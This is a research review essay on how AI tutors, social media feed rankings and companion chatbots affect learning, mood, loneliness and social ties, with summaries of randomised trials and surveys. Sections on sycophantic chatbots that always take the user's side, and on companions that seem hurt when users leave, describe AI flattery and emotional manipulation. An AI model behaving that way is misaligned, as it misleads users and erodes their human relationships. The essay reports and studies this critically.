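
*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of randomised experiments with about 1,200 people. Participants worked on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant performed better while they had it. After losing it, they performed worse than those who had worked alone and were more likely to give up. About ten minutes of help was enough to produce these effects.

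The researchers suggest that getting quick answers teaches people to expect them. A simpler explanation is that losing a tool halfway through is frustrating, and that people who had been working alone were already warmed up. Both explanations predict a drop straight afterwards, but only the first gives reason to expect the drop to grow with months of use.

A field experiment in a Turkish high school found that the design of the assistant makes a great difference. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints without giving the answer, or only their books and notes.

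| Help during practice | Practice grades | Exam grades without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Both rows compare students who had a chatbot with students who didn't. Students with the standard version often asked for the solution, so they practised less mathematics. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, but even excellent practice sessions didn't lead to better exam results.

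Other tutors have produced gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The teachers had designed the tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time. The tests came soon after the lessons, so the study shows good short-term learning rather than better concentration.

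These three studies concern what happens when people use a machine for part of their thinking, and the results depend heavily on which part. A student who asks for a hint, unlike one who asks for the answer, still has to work through the problem. None of the studies tested personalisation or sycophancy.

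## Effects of feed ranking on mood and wellbeing

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter's algorithm recorded how people felt moments after reading each tweet. To find out whether a ranking changes how people feel for longer, researchers have to change their feeds for days or months. They can do this without the platform's help by using a browser extension, a small program installed in a web browser, to alter the page before it appears.

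When a participant opens X, for example, the extension intercepts the posts X sends and forwards them to the researchers' server. The server scores the posts and returns them in a new order, which the browser displays as if X had chosen it. The method works only on computers, because the extension can't change what a phone app shows.

### A week with more or less hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 US users of X, all Democrats or Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In the first three days, when they left every feed unchanged, hostile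 posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

For the following week, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with a control group whose feeds were unaltered. In the first, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut the number of hostile posts this group saw by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised the number seen by 23%.

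Short surveys inside the feed measured how people felt at that moment. A longer survey the day after the experiment measured how often social media had made people feel each emotion over the past week. The table shows the differences from the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
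| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Neither experiment changed how calm or excited people felt, and the survey afterwards found no significant change in any emotion.

The position of the surveys helps explain these results. The extension placed each survey just after an inserted hostile post, or where a hostile post would have been if the researchers hadn't moved it. People shown added hostile posts were therefore often rating their anger seconds after reading one. This may also be why adding about 11 hostile posts a day raised anger as much as moving 85 a day further down the feed lowered it.

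Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects on emotion were probably short-lived. That seems likely, but the later survey could have missed a small lasting change, because participants had to recall a whole week on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". The change in feelings towards the other party did last, at least until the next day. Three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

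Short videos may affect mood in a similar way. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) reports that a week of videos with a positive slant affected viewers' emotions very differently from a week of videos with a negative slant.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

The largest test of this kind, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five new feed algorithms with the normal ones on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 US adults. Three of the algorithms came from a competition in which researchers proposed feeds that would be better for society and a panel of judges helped to choose among them. The organisers added the other two. A control group of 2,729 people kept the normal rankings, and everyone else had one of the new ones on every site they used.

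The researchers' server could remove, add or reorder posts. The control group's posts also went through it but came back unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally. Adverts and posts without text stayed where they were. Everyone saw their normal feed for at least the first two weeks, so the researchers could compare how much each group changed.

They measured three outcomes that matter here:

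- Polarisation combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party.
- Experience combined four questions about the past two weeks on each site: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world.
- Wellbeing was a standard five-item questionnaire about the past two weeks, with statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed".

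The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A minus sign means less polarisation, a worse experience or lower wellbeing, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
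| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied stereotypes about either party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that voters of both parties were likely to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
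| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Diverse Approval is an example of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people on opposing sides value. It used a language model to estimate what each side would think of a post. Challenging Stereotypes looked for surprising posts, such as news that Texas was producing more solar power than California.

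The fall in polarisation was very small. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party's voters than towards the other side's, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this would undo roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. But the margin of error is about as large as the effect, so the comparison is uncertain, even though the fall in the combined measure of polarisation was statistically significant.

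People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 19 more on X (about 11%). The team published these as results for all five rankings, but they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five would be 17 seconds less on Facebook, 7 less on Reddit and only 8 more on X, mainly because Diverse Approval cut time on X by 30 seconds. Either way, at least three of the rankings increased time on X while slightly reducing hostility or leaving it unchanged, so a company's existing feed isn't always the one that keeps people longest.

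The decline in users' experience is less likely to be due to chance than the fall in polarisation, because it was more than three times its standard error, while the fall in polarisation was just over twice its standard error. Most of the decline came from two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and admits that it never really tested the rankings on users before the trial.

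Content that contradicts the reader's beliefs seems to explain the results for Challenging Stereotypes better than the loss of posts from accounts participants followed, which the new posts had pushed out. Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from strangers, but it had almost no effect on people's experience.

### No detectable effect on wellbeing

None of the five rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing. The combined estimate was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.037, so an average gain or loss much larger than 0.04 SD is unlikely. The effects also did not clearly differ between men and women, Democrats and others, or white and non-white participants.

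However, four of these rankings were meant to reduce polarisation, and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news, which it didn't do. None was designed to make people happier. A ranking designed to improve sleep, friendships or body image might have a different effect.

The extension also reached only a small part of people's social media use. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day actively using the three sites on their computers, while half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Much of the rest was probably on phones, where the rankings were unchanged.

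Although the trial lasted six months, participants had been shown a new ranking for only three to four months when they answered the last survey in mid-January. For some people on Facebook, it was less than three months. The two Uprank Bridging rankings started on 6 September. The other three started in early October, except on Facebook, where they started on 21 October.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 55% kept it for a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People with new rankings were no more likely to stop answering than the control group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who remained were unusually persistent, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

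To measure momentary feelings, the team also surveyed people within their feeds about whether the site had made them angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no effect, but they received only 2,297 answers, too few for a precise estimate, so the trial doesn't contradict the brief changes in anger that Piccardi and colleagues found.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether

Quitting a service has a small but measurable effect on how people feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) describes two experiments with about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for only the first week, then compared the two groups on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

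People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better than those who left for one week, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. A gain of 0.06 SD would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram from women under 25, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

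Deactivation removes the whole service, so these figures do not isolate the harm done by the algorithm, though they are sometimes read that way. A person who leaves Facebook also loses birthday reminders, neighbourhood groups, adverts, notifications and arguments with relatives, and gains some free time. In the weeks before an election, they also miss a lot of political news. They would lose nearly all of this even if Facebook had always used a chronological feed.

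The harm from ranking could be larger than the 0.06 SD gain from quitting. For example, if ranking lowered mood by 0.10 SD and contact with friends raised it by 0.04 SD, quitting would bring a net gain of 0.06 SD. Ranking could also be harmless or helpful, with all the harm coming from time lost to the app. Only trials that change the ranking alone can separate these possibilities, and Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X found no effect on life satisfaction.

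### How teenagers come across self-harm content

All the experiments above recruited adults without selecting for vulnerability. Teenagers or people who are already depressed may be most at risk from a feed, but most of the evidence on these groups comes from surveys and interviews.

*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 survey of pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges in England. Of the 28,797 who answered the question, 34.5% had come across content about self-harm online in the past month, including 42% of girls and 24% of boys. More than half of those who had seen it had seen it only once or twice.

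Most hadn't gone looking for it. Among pupils who said how they had come across the content, the routes were as follows (they could choose more than one):

| Route | Share of pupils who had seen such content |
|---|---|
| It appeared in a feed or as a suggestion | 66% |
| It was part of unrelated content | 24% |
| They found it by accident, for example through a misleading link | 12% |
| Someone shared it with them | 8% |
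| They searched for it | 7% |
| Other | 15% |

Feeds and suggestions therefore showed self-harm content to more than a fifth of all the pupils who answered. *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026), a briefing from the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns on the issue, reports that 34% of those aged 13 to 17, and 47% of girls, had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week. The charity's figures cover more topics over a shorter period, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for pupils.

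Pupils who had seen self-harm content were lonelier, more anxious and more depressed on average than those who hadn't, even if they had only seen it unintentionally. The feed may have made them feel worse, or it may have recommended such posts because of what they were already watching. Bear and colleagues can't tell which, because they surveyed each pupil only once. They also didn't ask what the content was like, and "content about self-harm" can include advice on recovery as well as graphic images.

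The researchers suggest a loop in which searching for such content leads the algorithm to recommend more of it. Of the pupils who had only searched for it, 70% had seen it more than once or twice, compared with 41% of those who had only come across it unintentionally. Recommendations don't explain this difference, because the search-only pupils said the content hadn't appeared in their feeds. Pupils who had met the content by several routes provide better evidence for a loop. This group saw it about as often as the search-only pupils did, and most of them had sought it out or received it from someone as well as coming across it unintentionally.

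Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described such a loop. A 19-year-old spoke of opening Instagram for a break while feeling low and hesitating over a few videos that matched her mood, after which "it just spirals". Others said that content about an old problem kept returning after their lives had improved. Some also said comforting videos gave them a sense of belonging. In November 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed this "rabbit hole effect", according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

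People who have seen self-harm content often say it harmed them. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people, most of whom had a history of self-harm. About 35% said seeing or sharing such content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and just over half said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. Of those who had self-harmed, 77% said they had done so more severely because of what they saw.

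The people who gave these alarming answers can't be sure what they would have done otherwise, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to take part. An Australian survey of people from the general population, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, also found that such content worsened the mood of most people who saw it.

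### Brain recordings and depressive symptoms

In a 2026 study by Carole Leung and colleagues, 60 psychology students, most of them women, watched one set of short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history (epocrates, *Content, not screen time, tied to depression*, 2026). As they watched, electrodes on the scalp recorded the balance of activity between the left and right front of the brain. More activity on the right is an indirect sign of negative emotion.

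Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos about friendships and relationships in their own feeds, and more negative and neutral ones. Their brain activity was also closer to the negative pattern when they watched those videos, but not when they watched the strangers' videos. The link between symptoms and feed content remained after the researchers accounted for total screen time.

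The study is a good reason to examine what people watch as well as how long. It can't show that the feed caused anyone's symptoms, because students who already felt low may have lingered on sad videos and so received more of them. Across all the students, personal feeds produced no more negative brain activity than the strangers' videos, and the students liked their own recommendations more.

An experiment could test the direction of the effect by resetting the accounts of randomly chosen people with depressive symptoms and tracking their mood. The researchers already suggest that users reset their accounts and follow people who post positive content. They are recruiting 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study.

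### Why the average effects are so small

The experiments have found almost no effect on lasting mood, while many teenagers and people with a history of self-harm describe serious harm. Both could be right, and there are three common explanations for the difference.

One possible reason the measured effects are small is that participants had too little exposure to the new feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for months, so the amount of exposure per day is a bigger concern than the length of the trial. If the browser extension reached only a tenth of a person's social media use, and effects grow in proportion to use, the result would be compatible with a change of 0.3 SD or more from re-ranking everything. But that would be at least five times the gain from leaving Facebook altogether, which is hard to believe unless the rest of Facebook does people a great deal of good. Low exposure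 therefore probably hides some of the effect, but probably not a huge effect for the average adult. No trial has tested how growing up with a ranked feed affects children.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. A gain of 0.3 SD for one person in ten would raise the average by only 0.03 SD, too little for the Challenge to detect. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* gives some reason to expect such differences. It reports that depressive symptoms rose more among young adolescents who reacted strongly to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off. Time spent on social media did not predict the rise.

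Researchers can test this explanation if they know which subgroup to examine. In a sample the size of the Challenge's, the margin of error for a subgroup of a tenth of the participants would be about 0.12 SD, small enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. The first survey recorded everyone's wellbeing, so the team could check whether people who were unhappy at the start responded differently. The published subgroup comparisons cover only party, race and sex, and no one under 18 took part.

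The third explanation is that ranking changes what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking promotes some messages over others, people who post learn what will spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. Someone who finds that furious posts reach ten times as many people as calm ones may start to write more of them. Clementson is writing about misinformation, but the same could happen with posts about extreme diets or staged displays of wealth.

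An experiment on individual users can't detect how ranking changes the supply of posts. Both groups in a trial choose from the same supply, so if ranking has already made it angrier, both groups get the angrier posts. The trial also doesn't change the supply, because an influencer with 100,000 followers has no reason to post anything different when only one or two of them have the extension. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt and partly because less polarised users like and share less polarising posts.

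This may be the most important gap in the evidence, but the argument can also be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. Clementson's commentary does not measure how much a change in the supply of content would affect mood, and nobody yet knows. Better content might make people feel better, but Add News supplied reliable journalism and worsened its readers' experience.

A real test would have to change the incentives of people who post. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries before others, then compare what people post and how users feel. It could also show randomly chosen creators a different measure of success, such as how many viewers said a video was worth their time, and see whether those creators make different videos.

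## Effects of weeks of chatbot use on loneliness, mood and social life

Talking to a chatbot often makes people feel better straight away. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some of them by De Freitas, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. The companion worked better than keeping a journal, watching YouTube or talking to an assistant built for practical tasks, mainly because people felt heard. When participants used a companion every day for a week, the relief continued but didn't build up across conversations.

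People may enjoy half an hour with a chatbot and still lack company as much as before. To study the effects over weeks, researchers have given people access to chatbots, changed how the chatbots behave and taken access away.

### Giving people a chatbot for several weeks

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and conversations that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. But people who used the chatbot more each day tended to have "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization", according to 404 Media's summary in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to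 a Chatbot*. Dependence here means emotional dependence, which is needing a chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it.

The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk to it, and people who were having a lonely month may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one for four weeks is better or worse than not using one.

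*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with questionnaire items such as "I feel I belong in my community". After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

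Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a larger and generally more positive effect on their relationships with family and friends. Their social health scores did not show this pattern, so their answers may have reflected fondness for the chatbot more than a change in their social lives. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 SD but could easily have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

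Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. Only the drop among students who texted a person was statistically significant.

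Students did report fewer negative feelings after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students exchanged a similar number of messages with both, so a lack of warmth or conversation doesn't explain the result. Li suggests that students missed being able to care for someone in return. They expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student.

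Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out a more practical difference: a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have given them a head start, and most participants weren't very lonely to begin with. The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier.

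### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship with the user. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a pattern of numbers that made the model's replies more relationship-seeking, for example by adding jokes, expressions of feeling or claims to have had human experiences. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to create five chatbots, ranging from cold and formal (−1) through the ordinary model (0) to intensely friendly (+1). The researchers also randomly chose whether people discussed personal matters or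 UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | None detected |
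| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 | Seemed to shrink |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

Over the weeks, people found the friendly chatbots less engaging but became sadder about losing them. Psychologists distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and people with an addiction can keep wanting something they no longer like much. The comparison with addiction is limited, though, because most of the extra sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some of it may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

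Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed, and 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would fit this description just because their ratings drifted at random, so 23% isn't the share who became dependent. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed personal matters instead of policy, it was about one more for every 11.

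People became most attached to the chatbot at a friendliness setting of about +0.5. The friendliest setting, +1, put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at +0.28 and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. The chatbot's memory made little difference to attachment, though participants clearly noticed it.

None of this improved or harmed people's wellbeing much. After a month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots had the same emotional health score as people with relationship-avoiding ones. The score combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the margin of error was only 0.05 SD. A second score, which combined loneliness and social connection, didn't differ significantly either.

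Those who had discussed personal matters scored 0.06 SD worse on emotional health than those who had discussed policy. This may be because discussing policy helped, rather than because discussing personal matters did harm. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters all month, and slightly worse than that of people who had discussed policy. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't assign people at random to a month of conversations or a single one.

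People who already use companion apps can become much more attached than the participants in these trials. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but less than a pet. When the company removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some described losing the companion they had known. Because these people had chosen the app and kept using it, their answers show how strong an attachment can become, but not how often people who try a companion become that attached.

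### Sycophancy and satisfaction with other people

A sycophantic chatbot could affect someone's relationships without changing their mood. Because it always takes the user's side, friends who are tired, busy or unconvinced may seem less understanding by comparison.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, both built on GPT-4o. Participants then predicted how a conversation about the problem with a friend, partner or relative would go. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic chatbot group expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 SD). The researchers measured these expectations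 after a single conversation and didn't check how hard the next talk with a friend actually was.

Their longest experiment lasted three weeks. They gave 1,400 US adults a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose these topics because flattery could do real damage there, so the results may overstate the effect of everyday use.

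People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They didn't spend less time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but by a smaller margin.

People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This difference seems to come mostly from how people rated the chatbot, since the two groups hardly differed in how well they felt other humans understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the smaller the gap was, the less satisfied people were with their social lives. The chatbot may have led people to expect more understanding from others, but the study didn't vary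 the gap directly, and people who were already growing unhappy with their friends might rate a chatbot more generously.

It is also unclear from the experiment which chatbot caused the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers asked about satisfaction every week, but people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied, for instance by helping them see a friend's side of an argument. The neutral chatbot was also unusual because the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from its replies.

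People felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, but mood didn't differ between the groups by the end. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

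Most people don't use chatbots for company, and the trials above can't show how ordinary use affects them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from May to July 2026, in which people stopped using AI. The researchers recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. One group stopped for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

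The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |

The fall in loneliness would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state, broader wellbeing or the time they spent working.

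Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth never used it socially, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. When asked afterwards how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group described an improvement, about the same share noticed little or no change, and 9% gave a worse or mixed report. Nearly one in five mentioned seeking more contact, and 8% said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague.

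Expectations may explain part of the result. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for sticking to it, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Someone who believes a break from technology is good for them may notice more conversations or remember them more fondly. If expectations were the whole explanation, mood and general wellbeing should probably have improved too. The difference in daily social contact also grew over the two weeks instead of appearing at once. But participants reported all of these outcomes themselves, so expectation remains a serious possibility.

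Uneven dropout is another concern. In the one-day group, 26% did not complete the trial's final survey, compared with 14% in the two-week group, which stood to lose a much larger bonus. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates.

Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 SD. They also said they were using AI less. ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them also showed lower use, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps people had revived habits, such as asking a colleague first, that lasted after the block ended. About 30% of the original participants didn't answer this survey, so it is too early to conclude that the benefit grows with time.

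### Following users for a year

No trial has assigned chatbot use for a year, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every three months for 12 months about their loneliness and their social use of chatbots.

The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and of similar size. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict a loss of connection.

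The results could differ because the broader measure is more stable and may be slow to register a real change, or because a single question can pick up a passing bad week. Folk warned against calling the result a spiral, because something else in a person's life, such as a divorce, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns without fixing every test in advance.

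*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented companions. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered another about a year later. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Among the rest, the number who described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the app intensively at first were later more likely to use it for companionship and to confide in it, whatever their original reason for using it.

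How much people had used the app at the start didn't directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Zhang and colleagues found only an indirect link, through the time people spent with others in person. Someone whose use at the second survey was one SD more intense than average spent about 0.17 SD less time with other people, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD of wellbeing. The size of the indirect link is the product of the two:

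0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

Even if every step is causal, the loss for a typical user is very small. Causation may also run the other way, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with wellbeing and current chatbot use. A person who became depressed during the year might have seen friends less and talked to Character.AI more as a result.

The 743 missing people make the figures even less certain. Most had left the website where the researchers recruited participants, so they couldn't receive an invitation. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, so the study has the least data on people who use companions a great deal and are content. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could observe.

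### How comfort and loneliness can go together

A chatbot can relieve loneliness at first but leave the same person lonelier a month later. Researchers usually explain this by displacement, meaning that the chatbot takes the place of something that would have helped more. In the trial with first-year students, those who chatted with the chatbot Sam became about 2% less lonely over two weeks, while those who texted a classmate became about 9% less lonely. A student who chats with Sam instead of a classmate therefore misses roughly seven percentage points of improvement, even though Sam itself does no damage. A student who would otherwise have texted nobody loses nothing by chatting with Sam.

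The student would find this harm hard to notice, because they feel better right after the chat and can't see the friendship that didn't form. Yutong Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which takes the edge off hunger without providing a meal, according to Stanford University (2026). The evidence is mixed on whether it reduces people's desire for human company. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more interested in AI companionship, but their social health didn't decline. Replika users in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano briefly wanted more company than the people playing word games did.

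Chatbots can displace social contact by taking up time or by reducing the need to ask other people for help. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who spent longest on ChatGPT each day didn't gain the most from giving it up, as they should have if time were the main problem. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. This favours the explanation based on need, in which long-time users have stopped asking other people for help. Even a trivial question about a leaking tap is a reason to talk to a neighbour. Search engines presumably removed many such reasons long ago, and AI assistants can now handle requests that once called for a person's judgement.

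In a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers, which De Freitas cites, a third said they had chosen an AI companion over a real person to talk about something important. They may have had no one suitable to talk to, or been too embarrassed. *Tailored to you* cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

Some companions express needs of their own, and De Freitas proposes that users may also come to feel responsible for them, especially when the companion seems hurt that they are leaving. Users may then give the app care that might have gone to a friend or a parent. Nobody has yet tested whether feeling responsible for a companion leads people to withdraw from others, but the idea could explain why some users find it hard to leave even when they aren't enjoying the conversation.

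In all these accounts, the effect depends on what a person would have done without the chatbot. Almost any result could fit them, so direct measurements of social contact are needed to support them. So far those measurements are inconsistent. In-person contact rose when people gave up AI assistants, but people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one.

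### Benefits for people with less company

If the main risk is that chatbots displace time with other people, they should do the most good for people who have little company to lose. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the people whose loneliness eased in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues were those who had felt lonelier beforehand. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, thinks AI companions could be valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet someone than students do.

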